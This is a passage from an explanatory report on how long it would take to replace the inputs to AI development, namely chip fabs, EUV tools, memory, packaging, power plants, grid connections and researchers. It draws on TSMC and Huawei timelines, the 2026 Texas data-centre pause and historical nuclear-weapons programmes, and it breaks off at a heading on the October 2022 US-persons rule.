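TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and said it would start production in 2024. It met that date, with commercial production starting in the fourth quarter, according to Focus Taiwan. High-volume production may have come a little later, since the US agency NIST had expected it by the first half of 2025.

The second Arizona fab's schedule has been less stable. TSMC (2022) said in December 2022 that it had begun construction and would start production in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. In October 2026 it was installing tools in the finished building and aiming to start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

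TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, began volume production in late 2024, TrendForce reports, about three years after the company announced it. The fab makes older, specialised chips, which are easier to make. TSMC's fastest schedule is for a fab in Taiwan. In October 2026 the company announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan and said it planned volume production in the first half of 2028, Wallstreetcn reports.

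| Fab | Starting point | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1, 5 nm family | announced May 2020 | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 4½ to 5 years |
| Arizona 2, 3 nm | under construction by December 2022 | planned for third quarter of 2027 | about 4¾ years |
| Kumamoto 1, older chips | announced late 2021 | late 2024 | about 3 years |
| Additional Tainan fab, 3 nm | announced October 2026 | planned for first half of 2028 | under 2 years |

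The starting points differ, and a company may do a lot of work on a site before announcing anything, so the Tainan figure probably understates how long TSMC took, but the gap between Tainan and Arizona is still large. In Tainan, TSMC adds a building to a cluster that already has the suppliers, the engineers and the manufacturing process. The changes to the second Arizona date also suggest that TSMC sets its pace partly by demand. None of these fabs was built in an emergency. A government that treated one as a wartime project could probably save some time on permits and construction, though it's less obvious how it would speed up yield learning.

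A fab abroad can also be out of date when it opens. TSMC has produced 3 nm chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2022, and Arizona will start making them nearly five years later. By then Taiwan will have been producing 2 nm chips for almost two years. The lag is deliberate, because a new process needs close contact with TSMC's research staff in Taiwan. The delay may be acceptable to a government that wants a secure supply of good chips, but the Arizona fabs are not a replacement if the standard is parity with Taiwan.

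Elon Musk's Terafab, a proposed chip project with Tesla and SpaceX, is a test of how quickly a newcomer can start making leading-edge chips. Musk wants a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That would be less than three years after he announced the project, and much faster than TSMC managed in the United States, even though TSMC already had a working manufacturing process. Musk admits that the schedule is very uncertain. Terafab might come closer to meeting it if TSMC ran one of Terafab's factories, which the two companies have discussed, but then we would learn little from it about how quickly newcomers can move.

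### The queue for tools

All this assumes that the tools arrive on time. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that its supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML had planned to be able to make 110 EUV machines a year by 2028, and may add about a dozen to that. The first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029. It is also holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, because it doesn't want to promise all its machines to the first few customers.

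TSMC nevertheless said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion, because it plans its capacity with toolmakers well in advance. Both companies can be right, because a shortage falls mainly on the buyers at the back of the queue, and TSMC is ASML's top customer. A newcomer that hasn't ordered yet may have to wait until 2029 for its first EUV machines. If it then needed one or two years to ramp up, it would reach volume production in 2030 or 2031, even if it had finished its building in 2028. The queue can therefore add years to a buyer's replacement time even when nobody is trying to cut that buyer off.

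### Replacing Taiwan

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could stop TSMC's production in Taiwan. VerWey attributed 92 per cent of the world's leading-edge contract chipmaking to Taiwan in 2021. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges the United States to make AI chips at home because of this risk. After such a stoppage, the United States and its allies could still buy every kind of chipmaking tool, but they would all be trying to buy at once.

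The best-known estimate, published in 2021 by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, is that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. That cost estimate now looks low, because TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona alone from $12 billion to $265 billion and is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

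Three years also looks short once the tools are taken into account. ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV machines, and many of them are in Taiwan. If 200 of those became unusable (an invented number), then at 110 to 122 machines a year ASML would need

200 / 122 ≈ 1.6 years to 200 / 110 ≈ 1.8 years

of its entire output to replace them, with nothing left for makers of memory. Adding nearly two years to Wei's three to five gives roughly five to seven years to restore the lost volume. Builders could put up the shells while ASML made the machines, which would shorten this. But the allies might also lose most of TSMC's engineers and its research centre, which would lengthen it, perhaps by more.

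Some replacement capacity already exists. TSMC makes chips in the 5 nm family in Arizona, where its second fab should add 3 nm chips in 2027, and its second fab in Kumamoto should make 3 nm chips in 2028. Samsung and Intel also have leading-edge fabs, but switching to them would take time because a chip designed for one company's process must be redesigned for another's. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says that moving to a new manufacturer takes about five years, including test chips and new capacity, though he has an obvious interest in his customers believing this. Desperate customers could probably switch faster, but Samsung and Intel would have far too little capacity for all of them.

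### What China makes without EUV

China has little trouble building fabs, but it has difficulty making the tools to equip them. Its fabs took an average of 675 days to build in the 2010s, eight months less than American ones, although VerWey points out that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix owned most of its large advanced fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, domestic suppliers provided 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025. They provided more than 40 per cent of the tools for etching and depositing thin films, but only 18 per cent of the lithography tools, most of which were for older chips or packaging.

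SMIC makes its 7 nm chips by repeated exposure on ASML immersion machines, and Huawei uses a newer SMIC process called N+3 for its Kirin 9030 phone processor. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, each wafer has to go through the lithography machine four times for that layer, so the fab gets fewer wafers from the same machines. Each exposure also has to line up with the last, and every additional step can create defects. By the yield formula above, these defects reduce yields most for large AI chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders have to estimate them.

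Huawei designs most of the relevant Chinese AI chips, under the name Ascend. It doesn't publish annual output either, but some of its figures allow a rough guess. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports the company's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", which are groups of tightly linked Ascend 910C chips. A full-size one has 384 chips, so 1,000 would contain at most 384,000. This is a running total, not a year's production, and it excludes chips that Huawei sold in other forms. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT, about two-fifths of that total, in a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

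Huawei clearly can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components, Inc. Russia reports. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, says it has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot even satisfy demand in China. He also says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures and that nobody has verified the claim. It may well be true, but the restrictions on Nvidia's chips would explain it more than the merits of Huawei's.

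The difference in quality is large too. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei's 910C has 60 to 70 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running language models, and about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in a low-precision number format. Both figures are rough, and the second uses a format that suits Nvidia's chip. But if they are even roughly right, Huawei was still short of the level Nvidia had reached about three years earlier, with the H100 in 2022. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run them.

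Huawei says it will close the gap quickly. It has brought the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029, with about twice the computing power in each generation. Those are the dates when Huawei expects to have each design on sale, but how many chips it can deliver depends on SMIC, which will be using much the same lithography machines. A designer can double a processor's power by putting more silicon into each package, but then each wafer yields fewer processors. Huawei also aims to use a design technique called LogicFolding to reach a transistor density comparable to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but a denser chip wouldn't relieve the shortage if SMIC could make it only in small numbers.

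So China can already make working AI chips, but it can't make enough for its own developers, and it can't reach parity until it has EUV. Even its current production depends on foreign equipment, because it makes every advanced chip with an ASML machine. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would forbid companies to service those machines and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to do the same. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. SMIC has also been testing a domestic immersion machine since September 2025, but the Financial Times compared it with a model ASML released in 2008. If servicing stopped soon, China's output would probably fall before domestic machines could make up the difference.

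### Memory and packaging

If L, M and P are the numbers of AI processors for which a country has enough logic chips, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity, then

output = min(L, M, P)

Suppose a country has enough logic chips for a million processors, packaging for 700,000 and memory for 400,000 (again, invented numbers). It can finish only 400,000 processors, and another logic fab would not increase that number. Replacing a supply of processors likewise takes as long as replacing the slowest of the three inputs, if work on all three starts together.

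High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because thousands of tiny vertical connections run through each stack of ordinary memory chips, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability yⁿ. For a twelve-layer stack, 89 per cent work if each layer succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent work if that rate falls to 95 per cent. Small differences in skill therefore cause large differences in output, and a manufacturer that makes good memory chips may still be years away from selling good stacks.

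CXMT, China's main maker of this type of memory chip, has the best chance of filling the gap. The trade press reported in 2025 that it aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. SK Hynix, the South Korean leader, began doing so in 2022, so CXMT would be about four years behind if it met its target. Memory makers have produced this generation with immersion lithography, so CXMT needs immersion machines but doesn't have to wait for a Chinese EUV machine. The MATCH Act would stop it from buying immersion machines or having them serviced. CXMT is due to receive one of the first domestic machines for testing. Huawei has also designed its own memory, but a manufacturer still has to produce it. Huawei hasn't said which components are behind its price rise, but memory is an obvious candidate.

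Packaging is probably the quickest of the three to replace, though it is scarce today even where no government restricts it. Wei told investors in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. When an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology, he said he welcomed it because customers who package their chips elsewhere will order more wafers from TSMC. This suggests that TSMC is not worried about losing control of packaging. However, TSMC leads in the largest packages, and it plans to move its next method, CoPoS, from a pilot line to production in a couple of years.

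Packaging features are also much larger than the circuits on a chip, so packaging doesn't need EUV. It is one of the few areas where Chinese lithography tools already sell. A Chinese packaging plant therefore looks much more like the first case in this section, where a builder can get most of the tools and needs a few years to install them and raise the yield. China would still need memory and logic chips to put in the packages.

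### How long installed chips stay useful

A country that loses its supply keeps the chips it already has, so its buffer depends mostly on how long they last. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, says AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient ones replace them, unlike the optical fibre that telephone companies laid in the 1990s, which stayed useful for decades. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over roughly five or six years.

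These lifetimes apply when better chips are available. Owners usually retire a processor because a new one does the same work with less electricity and space, not because the old one has failed. During a cut-off they couldn't buy new chips, so they would keep the old ones until they failed or cost more to run than their work was worth. The buffer could last longer than the lifetimes in the accounts, although nobody seems to have tested how long a large group of AI processors will last at full load.

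The buffer also depends on how quickly the owner was buying before the cut-off. Suppose that each chip lasts six years and that a company bought twice as many every year, so that its purchases were in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Most of its chips are then nearly new. After three years without supplies it has lost the three oldest groups, which is

(1 + 2 + 4) / 63 ≈ 11 per cent

of the total. After four years it has lost 24 per cent, after five 49 per cent, and after six everything. A company that had bought the same number each year would already have lost half after three years. The AI boom has thus given the largest buyers an unusually long buffer, provided that they only want to go on doing what they do now.

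Existing chips provide almost no buffer against losing access to new ones for anyone who wants to keep up with the frontier. If each year's chips were twice as powerful as the previous year's, as Huawei promises, a stock bought in 2026 would have an eighth of the power of an equally large stock bought in 2029, even if every chip still worked. A developer that trains a larger model each year would notice the loss of new chips within months, while a ministry that runs existing models might not notice for years.

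## How long does it take to replace power plants and grid connections?

A developer in the United States that orders large gas turbines today will probably wait about five years for a gigawatt (GW) of power. A developer willing to pay more and use smaller, dirtier machines can get its first hundred megawatts (MW) within months and most of a gigawatt in two to three years. Most of the delay comes from full order books and long queues, but a government can also delay projects deliberately, as the governor of Texas did in August 2026.

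Developers now plan single AI sites that would use a gigawatt of power, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. Such a site needs power plants, transformers to change the voltage, switchgear to isolate faults, a grid connection, and permits for much of this. As with the parts of an AI processor, the total wait depends on whichever item takes longest.

### Turbines, transformers and the alternatives

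Developers favour gas because gas plants run day and night and take up little land. Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in March 2026 that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) reports a wait of "three years or more" at Siemens Energy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* gives seven years as the longest wait.

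A buyer who finds one manufacturer fully booked has few others to try. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power serve over 75 per cent of the gas projects under construction, according to the energy research group RMI. Mitsubishi Power's head of EMEA told S&P Global that order books are full through 2030. GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031 and had a backlog of 116 GW by the middle of 2026, reports Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. The company planned to raise its output to about 20 GW a year in 2026. At that rate the backlog represents

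116 / 20 = 5.8 years

of work.

Noble says that prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, a gigawatt costs $3 billion, which is still little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that chips for a site of that size will cost. Data-centre operators can therefore afford to outbid electricity companies for early delivery. The operators already make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas-equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

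High prices also lead manufacturers to add capacity. ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its capacity to make large turbines between the 2024 and 2030 fiscal years. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027. The five-year wait therefore reflects the present boom and may not last.

Large transformers take less time. Clean Power Press (2026), an anonymous website, gives 24 to 36 months for the units that raise a power plant's voltage to that of the grid. It is a weak source, but Wood Mackenzie's estimate for mid-2025, about 144 weeks, is in the same range. High-voltage switchgear also has long waits, so developers usually order it at the same time. A developer who found turbines quickly might still have to wait for this equipment.

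A large solar farm takes one to two years to build, but a data centre also needs power at night. In sunny parts of the United States, panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady gigawatt requires 4 GW of them. Batteries to cover 14 dark hours would need to hold 14 gigawatt-hours, and more for cloudy weeks. A developer could build in stages and keep gas plants for bad weather, which would probably be faster than waiting for large turbines. But the panels alone would take up roughly 100 square kilometres, and few sites have that much land next to them.

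A new nuclear plant is the slowest choice. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years to build, from 2013 to the start of commercial operation in 2023. Reopening a closed reactor is quicker. In September 2024, Constellation, an American power company, announced that it would restart one at Three Mile Island by 2028 to supply Microsoft, and it later moved the date up to 2027. But very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

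### Two queues for the grid

Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, and people often confuse the two queues. The best-known American figures, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual study *Queued Up*, cover power plants and storage. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition, developers had 2,061 GW of projects in the queues, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The median project took well over three years to go from its request to a signed connection agreement, and more than five to start operating.

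Waits are much longer than in 2005, when the median was 20 months, according to the trade association Advanced Energy United (2026), but they may now be falling. Projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Most of these projects would have joined the queue before federal reforms took effect in 2024, so their waits are a poor guide to how long a new applicant will wait. Several grid operators have also opened fast tracks for plants they consider essential to reliability.

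The median times to operation cover only finished projects, and most projects are not finished. Of the capacity developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. The grid operator does not cause all of the delay, since a developer may spend part of those five years looking for land, customers or money.

Data centres join a different queue because they take power from the grid. In Texas, large users have requested 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility regulator, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A 2025 state law requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests, which suggests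 that speculative and duplicate requests inflated the total. Speculative requests still slow down the serious ones, because engineers have to work out which lines and substations the grid would need if every project were built.

### How xAI powered its Memphis site in months

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided most of these waits. In 2024 it took over a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and says it had 100,000 Nvidia processors installed there in 122 days. The local utility could not supply nearly enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility for the region, approved 150 MW from the grid in November 2024.

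In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, used aerial images to count 35 turbines on the site, with about 420 MW of combined capacity. xAI had applied for permits for 15. County officials held that turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year, which the law center disputed. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. The law center estimated that all 35 could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, near neighbourhoods with already poor air.

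Small turbines also burn more gas for each unit of electricity than a large modern plant. But a rough calculation shows why a developer would accept this. At $30,000 each, 100,000 processors cost $3 billion, and if they stay useful for five years, each idle month wastes

$3 billion / 60 = $50 million

Suppose the temporary turbines add 5 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour (an invented figure), or about $5.5 million a month at 150 MW. The developer could pay several times that and still save money by starting early.

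Memphis is an imperfect guide to a gigawatt site because xAI already had a building and needed only a few hundred megawatts, at a time when small turbines were fairly easy to get. They are now scarcer. In March 2026, Noble put the wait for smaller turbines at 18 to 36 months. ITHome reports that in September the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries said its orders for small and medium turbines stretched about five years ahead. Other manufacturers may still have room for new orders, but the wait gets longer as more developers order small turbines.

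A campus in Abilene, Texas, is closer in size. Builders began work on it in mid-2024 for Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners. By September 2026, a little over two years later, they had delivered six of its eight buildings. Kern says the research group Epoch AI equates those six to 618 MW. Kern thinks the Texas projects that are getting built tend to have their own power and a committed customer. Chevron, for example, is building a plant to supply Microsoft without using the grid.

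Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are another way to avoid the queue. Bloom Energy, a large American supplier, said in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre for Oracle within 90 days. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, so a single customer needing 1 GW would take six months' output.

A developer can also look for a closed factory or power station that still has a high-capacity grid connection, or offer to use less power when the grid is strained. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly electricity, equal to 22 hours at full load. Such an agreement can spare a developer the wait for new power plants and some new lines, but the developer still has to wait for its own substation and transformers.

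### The United States and China

China's National Energy Administration reported that the country's generating capacity grew by more than 500 GW in 2025. The U.S. Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of additions in the United States, roughly a tenth as much. Much of the new capacity in both countries was solar, which produces only a fraction of its maximum output over a year, and the American total includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. These differences are too small to explain the gap.

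American electricity demand stayed roughly flat for two decades, so power companies had little reason to keep building quickly. They now have to serve data centres, whose demand Goldman Sachs expects to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to ITHome. A one-gigawatt site is equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the generating capacity the US adds in a year, so the country as a whole can supply it, but the developer's problem is getting that much power to one place by a particular date.

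Connection times are harder to compare. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* found that a small warehouse could get electricity in 32 days in China and about 90 in the United States. Those figures are a poor guide to gigawatt connections, and the bank later ended the series after finding irregularities in its data, including some for China. Better reasons to expect shorter waits in China are that state-owned companies plan most of its lines, the government steers data centres towards inland provinces with spare power, and the country makes much of the world's electrical equipment. Plentiful power also lets Chinese developers run more of their less efficient chips.

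### Who could cut off the power?

A foreign government can cut off a country's chip imports by signing an order, but most of the country's power plants would keep running. To disrupt the power supply, foreign governments usually have to restrict fuel or equipment. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could leave its data centres and fabs without power. Countries with their own coal, gas, sunlight or rivers are much less exposed.

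A foreign supplier could also refuse to sell turbines or batteries. Akimitsu notes that shifting to renewables increases dependence on refined minerals, because grid batteries need graphite and lithium. He gives graphite processing, which China dominates, a concentration score of 8,649 out of 10,000. A ban on graphite would delay new batteries, but existing ones would keep working. For the United States or China, a foreign embargo on power equipment would mostly lengthen a wait that developers already face.

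Domestic authorities have more direct control. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre in the queue before letting any proceed, and to refuse connection to any project that did not comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). He wanted details of each project's owners, tax breaks, water, electricity and effects on its neighbours. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the regulator had already asked 377 data-centre companies about water and power, and only 28 had replied.

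The order mainly affected sites of 75 MW or more, which ERCOT was studying together as a batch. ERCOT also planned to question sites between 25 and 75 MW. It paused the studies but did not ask to move the April 2027 deadline for the results. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) concluded that the order was not a moratorium on development. Linklaters points out that the order did not affect data centres already in operation. Jacobs lists two further exemptions: sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and projects that bring their own power.

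On 21 September, Abbott narrowed the exemption for on-site power. He told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects until ERCOT had finished, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). A developer with gas turbines can do without a grid connection, but it generally can't run the turbines without an air permit.

The halt was incomplete and short. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners noticed the agency was still clearing some construction permits, and that it then suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter.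 KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the regulator a week later. If approvals resumed then, the pause on grid connections would have lasted about four and a half months.

### Does control of electricity give anyone power?

There are good reasons to doubt that the Texas pause gave the governor much leverage. It didn't affect running data centres, and developers could build in another state. It probably didn't delay many of the projects it did cover, because they were already waiting for equipment. A developer that has ordered turbines for 2031 and needs a year to connect them could wait several years for approval and still finish on schedule. A pause of a few months gives the governor no leverage over a developer with such a long wait for equipment.

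But a developer with turbines on site and an almost finished building has no such buffer. If it moves, it has to find land, apply for new permits and join another queue. Judging by Abilene, it would need two years or more to get back to where it was, whereas a governor can impose a pause in a day. The threat of a pause is therefore strongest against projects that are nearly ready, provided the developer believes the pause could last longer than it is willing to wait.

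Other places can also block new data centres. Jacobs reports that New York has a statewide moratorium on them. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). Each such decision makes moving less attractive. A national government could block new sites across the whole country, and a developer would then have to look abroad, where it might face limits on exporting its chips.

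Texas also got most companies to answer its questions once their grid connections depended on it. Only 7 per cent of companies had answered the regulator's earlier survey, but by early December 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had replied to ERCOT's questionnaire, which ran to more than 250 questions. The two groups are not identical, and answering questions is a small concession. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, which was optional.

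Control of electricity is therefore a real source of power, but mainly for a government over developers in its own territory that have not yet connected to the grid. A government has less power over existing sites. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The 2025 Texas law requires new large users to accept being cut off during a grid emergency, but a governor who used that power to win a dispute with an AI company would probably end up in court.

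## How long does it take to replace researchers and engineers?

A laboratory with enough money can hire an experienced AI researcher in weeks or months, but training a new one takes roughly seven to eleven years. Experienced people seem to need about two years to become a team that can build a leading AI model, and teams that make physical products that are hard to manufacture usually need longer. A government that wants to deny researchers and engineers to a rival has to stop the rival from hiring them, which is difficult because they can move abroad.

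### Training, hiring and building a team

An American doctorate in engineering or the physical sciences usually takes five to six years. The graduate then needs practice on very large systems, which few universities can afford. Nobody seems to have measured how long that takes in AI, but two to five years is a plausible guess, for a total of seven to eleven. Developers can shorten this by hiring people before they finish a doctorate. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says that much of China's best AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT, less than four years earlier. Most of these people had presumably studied mathematics or computer science before then, so that period covers only the last part of their training.

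Hiring is much quicker. In the summer of 2025 Meta staffed a new AI laboratory within a few months, largely with people from its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. But hiring only moves researchers between employers, so it can't fix a national shortage unless developers recruit abroad. China does, as the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen show. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* names two more recent cases: Song Yuhang, an AI chip researcher who trained at Oxford and joined Nanjing University, and Da Bo, who had worked on projects linked to TSMC's 3 nm plant in Japan.

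New colleagues also need time to learn to work together, but two companies founded in 2023 built strong models in less than two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its quality surprised American competitors. xAI, which started with staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had a model close to the frontier by February 2025. DeepSeek had a head start because it grew out of a hedge fund that already ran large computing clusters. Both companies also succeeded, and including start-ups that hired good people but failed would raise the average time.

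### What weapons designers could not write down

The best-known study of how long such skills take to relearn is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether the world could lose the ability to build the bomb if its designers retired without successors. They studied the wartime work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later programmes in other countries. They also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory.

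The physicists who planned Los Alamos underestimated the work. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and about three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Most of the extra work was engineering. For example, the staff had to learn to mould high explosives without cracks or bubbles and to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode.

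By the 1980s bomb designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement. They considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive yield "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. In one manufacturing step, workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface, and the human eye was better than any instrument at telling when it was clean. The United States had only about fifty good designers. Designers said that a newcomer with a background in the right kind of physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

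MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if making the bomb depended mostly on written knowledge, later countries should have been able to copy the bomb much more quickly. The dates below come from MacKenzie's account.

| Country | Effort begins | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
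| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No one who had designed a bomb |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, but little on weapon design |

Britain's atomic bomb programme is the most useful case because it had both written knowledge and experienced people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles needed to build it. Britain eventually had more than 1,000 non-industrial staff on the weapons work alone, and it changed the design it had meant to copy.

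Livermore had an even better start when it opened in 1952, because its staff could read Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests still fizzled, its first hydrogen bomb test produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and it had no success until March 1955. However, some of those failures happened because it deliberately tried new designs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a country that stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation would have to repeat much of the original work, even if it kept the documents. They inferred this from first-time learners, since no country had yet lost the skill and recovered it. The United States provided a small example in the 2000s, when it needed to make more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, but had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left. The government's auditors reported in 2009 that the problem had cost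 $69 million and helped delay the refurbished warheads by a year.

The table doesn't isolate the time needed to learn bomb design, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. That was a huge industrial task, and Britain had fewer resources for it than the United States. MacKenzie says the evidence doesn't support any claim of the form "it takes x years". He admits that some designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because doing so helped the case against a ban on nuclear tests. Later steps can also be quicker. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb took less time than it had.

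### Chip engineers and people who train models

The nuclear findings apply well to chipmaking. Process engineers also work with materials that vary from batch to batch and machines that behave slightly differently, and they learn by trial and error. TSMC sent hundreds of its new American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, before they worked in Arizona, even though they already had engineering degrees and TSMC had already worked out the manufacturing process.

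A country that buys equipment still needs skilled researchers and engineers. Before 1991 Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its bomb programme, but MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled staff held back both its uranium production and its weapon design.

A rival can save a lot of time by hiring someone who has led the work before. Liang Mong-song, who had worked for TSMC and Samsung, became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In a resignation letter in December 2020, he wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in just over three years, and that this would take most companies more than ten. He was in a dispute with his board and had reason to overstate his record, but SMIC did go on to sell 7 nm chips. SMIC had foreign machines to make them with, an advantage that a team trying to build its own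 EUV machine does not have.

Training a large AI model depends less on this kind of knowledge. A developer can copy software exactly, whereas the British never managed to cast explosives in precisely the right shape. Engineers can also record what happens during a training run and restart it from a saved copy, while a nuclear test destroys the instruments closest to the explosion.

Judgement still matters because big runs are expensive and few people have managed one. A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. In 2022 Meta published a log of how it trained a large model, OPT-175B, which showed that hardware failures had caused at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. A newcomer can read what went wrong, but still needs people who can tell a faulty machine from a mistake in the training method. In AI, a handful of experienced recruits can probably supply much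 of what a new team lacks, which may be why xAI, which hired such people, caught up faster than the nuclear programmes did.

### The US-persons rule of October 2022

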